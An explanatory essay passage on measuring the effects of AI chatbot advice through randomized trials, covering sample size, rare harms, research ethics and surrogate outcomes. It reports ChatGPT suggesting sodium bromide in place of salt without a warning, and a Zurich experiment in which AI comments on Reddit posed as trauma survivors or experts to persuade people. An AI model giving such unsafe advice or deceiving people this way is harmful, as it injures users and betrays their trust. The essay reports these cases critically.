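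Now suppose that human advisers use the chatbot, and that researchers randomize the advisers, each of whom sees 90 people. Clients of the same adviser will probably have slightly similar results. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between advisers. If it is 0.01, researchers have to multiply the sample by

1 + (90 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.89,

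which raises it to about 20,400 people per group, or 227 advisers. Seeing more clients per adviser helps only up to a point. With fewer than about 108 advisers in each group, the trial could never reach 80% power, however many clients each of them saw.

For the third example, suppose a career chatbot improves well-being by 0.1 points more than people's usual sources of advice do, on a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2. This is an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 6,300 people per group if everyone assigned to the chatbot uses it and nobody else does. If the chatbot improves well-being by 0.5 points compared with no help, researchers could detect that with about 250 people per group. The comparison with usual sources is more useful, but it needs 25 times as many people.

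If the two groups differ in uptake by only 25 percentage points, the effect of the offer is a quarter as large, and the trial needs 16 times as many people, or about 100,000 per group. *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, describes a financial education experiment in which 0.8% of people took up the offer. By the same rule, that experiment would have needed more than 15,000 times the sample required at full uptake. The rule overstates the sample needed when the people who would gain most from the advice are also the most likely to use it.

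Calculating the effect on compliers does not solve this problem, because dividing by uptake increases the estimate and its standard error by the same factor. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* therefore recommends allowing for low uptake when choosing the sample size. The sample size should also allow for dropout. If researchers expect to lose 20% of participants, they should divide the required number by 0.8, which raises it from 6,300 to nearly 7,900.

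### Why the effects of advice are usually small

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is worth looking for, because successful advice can have effects of about this size. The Dutch emails to job seekers raised employment by 2.9 percentage points, or about 0.06 standard deviations.

The average effect of advice shrinks at each step between the conversation and the outcome. Suppose a chatbot persuades 40% of its users to try a change they would not otherwise have made, half of them go through with it, and those who do gain half a point of well-being. One user in five is noticeably better off, but the average gain across all users is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 points, which researchers have to detect among everything else that affected people's well-being that year.

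Advertisers face an extreme version of this problem. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analyzed 25 large online advertising experiments. In their main example, customers spend an average of $7 with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. With a 50% profit margin, a campaign that costs 14 cents per person earns a 25% return if it raises sales by 35 cents per person. That increase is less than 0.005 standard deviations, so by the formula above, a trial would need about 720,000 people per group to distinguish it from zero. Distinguishing it from the effect of a campaign that breaks even would take about 18 million per group. Most advice aims at bigger changes than a 35-cent increase in spending, but people's earnings also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to advice.

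Research on nudges, such as reminders or changes to a default option, suggests that published studies are a poor guide to how large an effect to expect. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) summarizes a comparison by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos. Nudges changed behavior by an average of 8.7 percentage points in studies from academic journals, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials by two large American "nudge units", which run such experiments for governments. DellaVigna and Linos had the results of every trial the units ran, whether or not the nudge worked. The journal studies typically had 484 participants and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, while the nudge units' trials typically had about 10,000 and could detect effects of 0.8 points.

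Suppose 20% of people already do what a nudge recommends. Researchers who expected the 8.7-point increase reported in the journals would recruit about 380 people per group, but they would need about 13,000 per group to detect a 1.4-point increase.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed a collection of published nudge studies whose average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results reduced the estimate to 0.04. For nudges that give people information, which are the closest to advice, it fell from 0.25 to zero. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies went unpublished, and some nudges may work well even if the average one does not. The nudge units' results did not need this correction, so they are more convincing.

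### How small trials exaggerate

Small trials often miss real effects, and when they do find one, they tend to overstate it. If the true effect is 0.05 standard deviations and each group has 200 people, the standard error is 0.1. An estimate then has to be at least 0.196 in size to be significant, which is almost four times the true effect. The table shows the same effect in larger trials.

| People per group | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration |
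|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8% | 0.24 | 4.8 times |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.11 | 2.3 times |
| 6,300 | 80% | 0.06 | 1.1 times |

In the smallest trial, about one significant result in eleven would also have the wrong sign, so helpful advice would appear harmful. A simulation by Gelman and Carlin, cited in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), found that at 6% power, significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% had the wrong sign.

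Medical trials often have low power. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) used the results of 23,747 trials to estimate that the median trial had only a 13% chance of detecting its treatment's true effect. A significant result from such a trial would overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9. They attribute the low power to many treatments working less well than researchers hoped, rather than to bad planning. They suggest shrinking each new estimate toward zero by an amount based on past trials, although someone might reasonably object that a chatbot trial has little in common with thousands of drug trials.

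Exaggerated results can also make the next trial too small. A team that planned around the 0.24 in the table would recruit about 270 people per group when it needed 6,300. If that trial found nothing, people might conclude that the advice had stopped working or that someone had made a mistake. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest effect that would matter, and using pilot studies to learn how much outcomes vary and how many people drop out, but not to estimate the effect.

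### Getting more from the same number of people

Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by measuring the outcome before anyone gets advice. If the advised group happened to start out happier, part of its later lead is probably just that head start, and researchers can subtract it. Technology companies call one version of this method CUPED. For each group, the adjusted average is

Ȳ − θ(X̄ − X̄ₐₗₗ),

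where Ȳ is the group's average outcome, X̄ is its average before the trial, X̄ₐₗₗ is the average for everyone before the trial, and θ is how much the later score tends to rise for each extra point at the start.

Adjusting for people's earlier scores multiplies the variance, and so the required sample, by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the earlier and later scores. If ρ is 0.7, the trial needs about 3,200 people per group instead of 6,300. If ρ is 0.3, the required sample shrinks by only 9%.

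The adjustment can also make estimates less precise. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, report that at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, it more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments. Those experiments used one value of θ for everybody, which can increase the error when the treatment affects people differently. Estimating θ separately for each group avoids the problem. The adjustment also needs useful earlier data, and there is none for an outcome such as whether someone will still like a job they have not yet started. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many experiments lack such data, and that for very skewed outcomes even a large reduction in variance may not be enough.

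If the outcome fluctuates, measuring it several times afterwards also helps. McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, recommends this for incomes and business profits. Averaging three months of a person's income cuts the variance by almost half if the correlation between months is 0.3, but by only 7% if it is 0.9. Averaging can hide the timing of an effect, though. If career advice takes a year to raise income, including the early months will shrink the measured effect.

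When uptake is low, the best remedy may be to get more people to use the advice. Raising the gap in uptake from 25 to 50 percentage points would cut the sample in the third example from about 100,000 per group to about 25,000.

Researchers can also pool several small trials. This works well if the trials are sound and all their results are published, but if only the significant ones are, pooling them gives an exaggerated estimate. A megastudy avoids this by testing many treatments at once on one large sample with the same outcome. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* describes one in which 61,293 gym members each got one of 53 programs to encourage exercise. Each program had only about 1,150 people on average. The best program raised weekly visits by up to 27%, but it probably came first out of 53 partly by chance, so its effect is likely to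 be smaller in a repeat trial.

### Finding out who benefits

Trials large enough to estimate an average effect are usually too small to show who benefits most. Suppose advice raises well-being by 0.0625 standard deviations among people with savings and 0.0375 among people without. The average effect is 0.05, but the difference between the groups is only 0.025.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) explains why that difference is so hard to detect. If half the participants have savings, researchers estimate each subgroup's effect from half as many people, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors. The standard error of the difference is therefore twice that of the average effect. Since the difference is also half as large as the average effect, researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people, or about 100,000 per group. A trial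 with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for this difference, and estimates that reach significance will be more than three times too large on average.

The factor of 16 depends on how much the effects differ. If the difference is as large as the average effect, the factor is 4. When advice helps one group and harms the other, as researchers reported for an AI adviser to Kenyan entrepreneurs, the difference may be easier to detect than the average effect. But researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some large differences by chance. *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain* handles this sensibly. It acknowledges that its trial was too small for subgroup tests and treats any differences found as ideas for larger trials.

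### Harm that trials are too small to see

The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice had 2,302 participants. If all of them had received advice and none had come to serious harm, that would put an upper limit on how common serious harm could be, but it would not rule out a rare harm.

If the true rate of harm is r, the chance that n people all escape it is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases is

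r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,302 people, it gives an upper limit of about 1 in 770. The real limit would be higher, because some of them were in the control group. It would be higher still for vulnerable people. If 200 participants had a history of depression and none came to harm, the rate in that group could be as high as 1.5%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and for how long. A well-being survey two weeks after the advice could miss someone who was in hospital and did not answer. Harms that also happen without the advice are even harder to detect, because researchers have to show that the advice made them more common. Detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would take about 23,500 people per group.

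Doctors sometimes learn about a rare harm from a single patient. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold after he became more paranoid, hallucinated and tried to escape. He later said that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had spent three months replacing table salt with sodium bromide he bought online. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter (the normal maximum is about 7). He recovered after three weeks in the hospital.

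Bromide poisoning is now so rare that the man would almost certainly not have had it if he had kept using ordinary salt. It is less certain that he would have kept using salt without ChatGPT, since he was already experimenting on himself and could have read about bromide elsewhere. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

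Researchers planning a trial of health advice probably wouldn't have thought to test people's blood for bromide. Now that the case is public, evaluators can put the same question to newer models, and doctors can ask patients with unexplained psychosis what they have been eating and where they got the idea. But nobody knows how many other people got a similar answer, or how many of them ignored it. Estimating how often people are harmed this way would require linking hospital records to OpenAI's records of conversations.

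## Ethical limits on experimenting with advice

If advice doubles the risk of serious harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial large enough to detect the increase will harm about 24 people in the advised group. Researchers can also wrong people without injuring them, by deceiving them or enrolling them in a study without their consent.

### Equipoise

Doctors face this problem whenever they assign treatments at random. In 1987 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed that they may do so while the expert community is genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a condition he called clinical equipoise. The condition can hold even if an individual doctor has a hunch.

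Most trials of career advice easily meet this condition, because hardly anyone has good evidence about whether a chatbot does better than people's usual sources. A trial that randomly told people with chest pain to wait at home would fail it. Giving the control group no advice is usually acceptable if its members can still ask anyone they like.

Uncertainty among experts about which option is better does not by itself justify an experiment. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, give the example of a trial that compared removing the whole breast with removing only the tumor. Even if experts had no idea which was more effective, a woman could reasonably care which one she got. Experts may likewise not know whether people with bad managers do better by leaving, but a man with a mortgage and a sick child has good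 reason not to risk leaving, so he has to be able to refuse.

### Consent, and what counts as research

The main American rules are in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Researchers normally have to tell people the study's purpose, length and foreseeable risks, what the alternatives are, and that they can leave at any time without penalty. A review board of at least five people, including a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution, weighs the risks against the likely benefits.

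The board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver and involves no more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the harm or discomfort researchers expect is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. This definition is hard to apply to advice. A chatbot's suggestion to resign might count as an everyday risk, since people often hear bad advice from friends, but losing an income is a serious harm, and a trial could make it more likely.

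The rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", but they don't define that phrase, as Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College notes in its guidance. They apply mainly to studies that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. They usually don't cover a company that randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a career chatbot to see which keeps more subscribers. A university that ran the same comparison with federal money would normally need a board's approval and users' consent, although the users would face the same risks.

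Partnerships between universities and companies can fall in between. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* tested vaccination messages on Meta's advertising platform. It reports that the University of Texas at Austin's review board approved the experiment without requiring participants' consent because Meta handled every interaction and the researchers saw only aggregate figures. This protected people's privacy but did not change how the ads might affect them.

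### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive and more negative posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effect was tiny, about one emotional word in every thousand.

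The paper argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where the academics had worked on the study, decided that its review board did not need to oversee the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The study therefore avoided review as a product test, even though a scientific journal then published it as research. Kramer apologized, and the journal published a statement of concern about consent and the chance to opt out, though it noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules.

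Scholars still disagree about the case. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* argues that Facebook manipulated and harmed its users. It also cites Michelle Meyer, lead author of the 2019 paper on objections to experiments, as a defender of the study, and others as opponents. The small average effect supports the defense, but an average over 700,000 people could hide a larger effect on those who were already depressed, and Facebook did not screen them out. Facebook could have asked for volunteers who agreed to have their feeds changed in ways it would explain later. This would have given people a choice, though the volunteers would have been less typical of its users.

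### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich case involved much more deception. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers secretly posted AI-written arguments in these debates. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments from 33 accounts that moderators later released.

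The researchers compared generic replies, replies tailored to the user, and replies from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds. For the tailored replies, other AI models guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. The system wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge picked the one to publish. In about 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, sometimes professional authority or personal trauma.

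The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on April 26. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

Researchers have studied AI persuasion, even hidden persuasion, with people who agreed to take part. This weakens the obvious defense of experimenting without consent, which is that people argue differently once they know they are arguing with a machine. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants consented, could stop at any time, and learned afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers gave an AI a secret incentive to steer people, avoided high-stakes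 topics, and revealed the incentive at the end. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports an experiment in which a custom-built chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The design did not require the chatbot to invent a personal history, such as surviving trauma, and the chatbot shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations.

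People who volunteer for a study may respond differently from people on a forum, so the Zurich researchers could have learned something that studies of volunteers could not show. But their experiment involved lying to people who had come to the forum to argue with other people. The lies would have been just as wrong if every user had received the same kind of reply and there had been no experiment.

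### Objecting to the comparison itself

People sometimes object to an experiment even though each option it compares seems harmless. Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. In one version the director prints the precautions on doctors' badges, in another he or she puts them on posters, and in others the director randomly assigns patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

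Health care workers reacted similarly. So did people who read about a walk-in clinic where patients already got one of two drugs depending on which doctor was free, though the effect was about 30% smaller. In the four experiments where the researchers coded participants' comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy, even though the patients in that version had no say either.

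Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation for people's apparent aversion to experiments. Suppose 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts. If a host randomly serves each guest either a dairy dessert or a peanut dessert, 60% have reason to object, even if nobody minds experiments. The researchers reanalyzed seven of Meyer and colleagues' nine scenarios, estimating how each person would have rated the worse of the two policies. Those estimates averaged 3.44 and the ratings of the experiments averaged 3.48, so the aversion disappeared. They argue that the other two scenarios, the hospital and the drugs, were unfair tests. In the hospital scenario, for example, only the director who runs an experiment has two lifesaving reminders available and withholds one from each patient.

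Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, responded with studies in which the same people judged both the policies and the experiment. Some still approved of the policies but objected to the test. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, report that a team led by Mazar reproduced the original effect but concluded from six modified versions that it does not generalize. Bas and colleagues reject that conclusion. Aversion to experiments seems to be real in some situations, but nobody knows how common it is. Before a trial of advice, researchers can show both versions to people like the intended users and drop any version that many of them find objectionable.

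### Is an untested release an experiment too?

Meyer and colleagues argue that an organization that applies an untested policy to everyone is running an experiment without a control group. They describe how Pearson, an education company, randomly varied whether its software showed students encouraging messages. Critics condemned the test, which showed that students who saw no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had shown the messages to everyone, probably nobody would have complained, and the company would not have discovered its mistake.

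The argument is even stronger for advice that might do serious harm. If advice ruins one person in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 6,500 people will ruin about seven of them. Releasing it to millions will ruin far more, and without a comparison the company may never find out. Yet organizations often have reasons to prefer the release. Norwegian government agencies surveyed for *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* found that when a program's effects were uncertain, it was easier to roll it out on a large scale than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could study it.

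One objection, based on consent, is that people do not agree, by asking a chatbot for advice, to have that advice chosen at random so that a company can learn from them. They probably assume they are getting the answer its makers think is best. Patients in medical trials often make a similar assumption about their treatment, which Paul Appelbaum and colleagues named the therapeutic misconception.

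Meyer and colleagues respond that an organization also acts without consent when it imposes one policy on everybody. That is true, but a critic can consistently demand consent in both cases, and Meyer and colleagues accept that this demand is often reasonable. Their argument works best where asking is impractical, as with posters on a hospital wall, but a chatbot can ask each user for consent before the conversation starts. The risk of an untested release is therefore a good reason to run a trial first, but a poor reason to keep it secret from users.

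### Why Levitt could let a coin decide

Researchers can experiment with advice on even major decisions when participants are willing. Levitt used coin tosses to give people random advice about whether to leave their jobs or partners. This would have been indefensible if they had thought the advice was expert, but his volunteers chose the question, knew that the answer was random, and could ignore it.

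People whose coin toss favored a major change were happier and more satisfied with their decision six months later, so Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about such changes. But the results come only from people who were undecided enough to visit a coin-tossing website and willing to answer surveys months later, so the results don't show that contented employees should resign. If people whose changes went badly were less likely to reply, the results would also make change look better than it was.

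The study was acceptable because the volunteers were undecided. Each had thought about the choice and failed to settle it, which put them in something like a personal state of equipoise, so neither side of the coin was clearly the worse option. They were also free to ignore the coin. *This outcome feels right!* notes that people who flip a coin over a difficult decision keep some control over the decision, because they notice whether they like the result and may disobey it or flip again.

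Researchers could adapt this design by recruiting people who are torn between two options and, with their knowledge, randomizing which one a chatbot argues for. But a persuasive chatbot is harder to ignore than a coin, so participants' freedom to reject its advice would protect them less. Indecision also doesn't make every option safe. A woman may be unsure whether to leave a violent husband, but researchers should not randomly encourage her to stay.

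### Safeguards

Before enrolling anyone, researchers can ask about suicidal thoughts, domestic violence and other emergencies, and refer people in crisis to human help. A crisis can also begin during a trial, so the chatbot needs safeguards too. The care assistant for older adults in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) screened both what people said and what it answered, and had rules for redirecting conversations about self-harm, abuse or medical advice. Kumar and colleagues told the model that edited their advice never to suggest starting, stopping or changing medication, and the UK AI Security Institute's trial also filtered out harmful advice.

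Someone other than the researchers should watch the results during the trial. Medical trials often appoint a data monitoring committee, typically three to seven independent experts including a statistician, who can see how each group is faring. Suppose nine people in a trial of money advice lose their homes, eight of them in the advised group. If the groups are the same size and the advice makes no difference, eight or more of the nine would be in the advised group only about 2% of the time, so the committee might reasonably pause the trial.

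The researchers should write down their stopping rules in advance, because checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a committee checks the main outcome at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as a result passes the usual 5% threshold, a treatment with no effect will appear to have one about 14% of the time. Tightening the threshold to about 1.6% at each check brings the overall rate back to 5%. Committees can reasonably accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than because of benefit, since losing information to a false alarm is less serious than letting real harm to participants continue.

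Another approach is to give more people the advice that seems to be working. In one version, called Thompson sampling, the chance of getting each kind of advice equals the current probability that it is the better one. Suppose two kinds of advice have each gone to 50 people, and the first succeeded for 30 of them and the second for 25. If the researchers began with no view about either success rate, there is about an 84% chance that the first is better, so the next person has that same chance of getting it.

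This protects participants, but the trial needs more of them. In the earlier example of advice that succeeds 60% or 50% of the time, a trial with equal groups needed 770 people. If 80% of participants got the better advice, it would need about 1,200. About 240 people would get the poorer advice instead of 385, but the trial would take longer, so everyone outside it would wait longer for the answer. Changing the proportions over time can also bias the result. If the job market improves just as more people start getting the first kind of advice, that advice will look better than it is unless researchers compare people who enrolled at the same time.

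Both methods work only if results arrive while people are still enrolling. If the outcome is income after a year and enrollment takes a month, everyone will have received the advice before the committee has any results to review.

After the trial, researchers should debrief participants by telling them about anything concealed and correcting any misleading advice, and should offer the control group whatever worked. These steps are adequate for a short experiment about choosing a phone plan, but they come too late for someone who has already quit a job because of misleading advice. Researchers should therefore not rely on debriefing to justify misleading people about irreversible decisions.

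### The people the safeguards leave out

Each of these protections can make a trial less informative about the users who are most at risk. Suppose a chatbot raises well-being by 0.1 points for 95% of its users and lowers it by 1.5 points for the other 5%, who are in crisis. The average gain across all users is 0.02 points. A trial that screens out the people in crisis will measure a gain of 0.1 points, five times the true average, and will miss the harm.

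People in crisis use chatbots, as the interviews and survey in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) confirm, and their experience may differ from other people's. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked people with mental health concerns which of fifteen AI behaviors they had encountered. Exposure was higher among people with active suicidal thoughts (a correlation of 0.31) and people who had been inpatients (0.33), but it was almost unrelated to how often people used AI. Results from healthier users may therefore not apply to people in crisis, even when both groups use chatbots equally often.

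Filters also limit what a trial can show. A trial with a strict filter measures the effect of the filtered chatbot, which is the right test only if the company releases the chatbot with the same filter. If the filter blocks all discussion of medication, the trial cannot show whether the chatbot's advice about medication is dangerous or useful.

One compromise is to start with people at lower risk. The care assistant is eventually meant for older adults with mild cognitive impairment, but its developers first tested it with 80 people aged 65 or over from the general population, to find problems before adding the difficulties of impairment. This is sensible as long as the later trial takes place. The American rules call for extra safeguards for vulnerable people, but such people can still be included. The Therabot trial, for example, recruited people with major depression.

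A careful trial of people in crisis would probably have a clinician ready to step in. It would therefore show how people fare with a chatbot backed by a clinician, but many people who ask a chatbot for help late at night have only the chatbot.

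## Using early signs in place of slow outcomes

If a 30-year-old asks a chatbot how much to pay into a pension, nobody can measure how the advice turned out until the 2060s. Advice about a marriage or a change of career may take ten or twenty years to judge, and the company will have replaced the chatbot many times by then. Researchers who can't wait use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for the slow outcome. Cancer-screening researchers, for example, count tumors found between screenings instead of waiting for deaths. For pension advice, a surrogate might be how much people are saving after six months.

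Web companies routinely rely on surrogates. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The companies' experiments typically last between three days and three months, but they care about results over quarters and years.

An early measure used as a surrogate for a slow outcome has to predict how the advice changes that outcome, which is harder than predicting the outcome itself. For example, people who check their pension balance often may retire richer, because people with more money have more reason to look. A chatbot that persuaded everyone to check every week would not necessarily make anyone richer.

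### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). He wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main requirement is that once we know someone's surrogate, knowing whether they got the treatment tells us nothing more about their outcome. If W is 1 for people who got the advice and 0 for people who did not, S is the surrogate and Y is the outcome, then

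P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Two people who are saving the same amount after six months should therefore have the same retirement prospects, whether or not a chatbot advised them. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists Prentice's other conditions: the treatment affects both the surrogate and the outcome, and the outcome depends on the surrogate.

The criterion fails if the advice affects the outcome other than through the surrogate. The chatbot might also persuade people to move their savings into a risky fund, which would not show up in the amount saved. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the criterion can fail even when the advice affects the outcome only through the surrogate, if something hidden influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Cautious people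 may save more and also make fewer expensive mistakes later in life. Past records would then overstate the benefit of saving, and advice that raised people's savings without making them more cautious would achieve less than the records suggest.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". In practice, researchers usually have to judge how far a surrogate falls short of it.

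### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, one such drug was approved based on its effect on heart rhythm.

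The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) measured deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient in the comparison. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count, according to Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

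Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves an early sign (the surrogate) but makes outcomes worse, even though people with a better surrogate tend to have better outcomes.

### How confidence could mislead

Advice could produce the same paradox. Suppose researchers want to know whether a career chatbot helps people into jobs they still like five years later, and they use confidence one month after the conversation as a surrogate. Without advice, half the people are confident, and 70% of the confident people succeed, compared with 40% of the others. The advice raises the share of people who are confident to 90%.

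| | Share of people | Success without advice | Predicted success with advice | Actual success with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident either way | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Confident only with advice | 40% | 40% | 70% | 35% |
| Not confident either way | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 55% | 67% | 53% |

The surrogate's predicted rise from 55% to 67% depends on newly confident people succeeding as often as those who were confident all along. But those who were already confident may have had better qualifications, which the chatbot's encouragement cannot provide. If the advice changed only people's confidence, the newly confident would still succeed 40% of the time and the overall rate would stay at 55%. In the table, they succeed slightly less than 40% of the time, so the advice does harm, perhaps because they apply for fewer jobs.

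*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with a higher surrogate value must have better outcomes within each group, the treatment must not lower the surrogate anywhere in its range, and treated people must do better than untreated people with the same surrogate value. The confidence example meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Among confident people, 70% succeed in the control group, but only 54% (49 of every 90) succeed in the advised group.

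Researchers who measured only confidence could not discover this, because they would not know who succeeded. A surrogate that gets the average effect right can also hide harm to some people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues that bounds how many people could be harmed this way.

### The surrogate index

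One early measure rarely captures everything that matters. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several and use older data to set the weight of each. The method requires early measures from a trial, and a separate set of older records containing both the same measures and the late outcome. The older records don't need to include who received advice.

Researchers start with the older records and work out how the early measures predict the late outcome. This gives them the surrogate index,

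μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average late outcome among people with early measures s and background characteristics x. They then use it to predict the late outcome of every person in the trial, in the advised group and the control group alike. Finally, they subtract the control group's average prediction from the advised group's.

Suppose that six months after getting advice, people save $20 a month more than the control group and owe $50 less on their credit cards. In the older records, each extra dollar of monthly saving at that stage is associated with $200 more at retirement, and each dollar less of debt with $3 more. The predicted effect of the advice is 20 × $200 + 50 × $3 = $4,150 more at retirement.

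This prediction is right on average under three assumptions. The trial must have a fair comparison, which random assignment provides. The early measures must together meet Prentice's criterion. And the link between early measures and late outcome must be the same in the trial as in the older records, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers cannot check the last two with the data they have, because nobody in the trial has a late outcome yet.

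Using several measures makes Prentice's criterion more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that judges advertisements by clicks. Clicks may have predicted purchases when the advertisements were informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in buying. A company that also measured the time people spent on its website would be less likely to mistake those clicks for interest in buying.

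### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a trial whose long-term results they already had. In the 1980s, a California program called GAIN helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the program group and 1,040 in the control group. Researchers had employment records for both groups over nine years, during which the program raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points.

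Athey and colleagues set the long-term results aside and tried to predict them from the early ones. Their older records came from 13,725 people in GAIN's trials in three other places, and they ignored who had been in the program there. The table compares the index's predictions with a simple projection, which assumes the average effect so far will last.

| Early data used | Surrogate index | Simple projection |
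|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 6 quarters | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 quarters | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index came very close to the true 6.4 points. The simple projection was nearly double the true figure because the program's effect faded. The index was also close on earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249.

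This is an impressive result, but researchers with a new program would not know that six quarters was enough. Anyone who had stopped after one quarter here would have concluded that the program did very little. Athey and colleagues could also use the late outcomes to test their assumptions. Prentice's criterion held up well at six quarters, since being in the program made almost no further difference among people with the same early record. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside worked slightly less in the long run than people elsewhere with the same early record, by more than chance would explain. A gap that is the same for both trial groups cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's, which may be why the prediction was still good.

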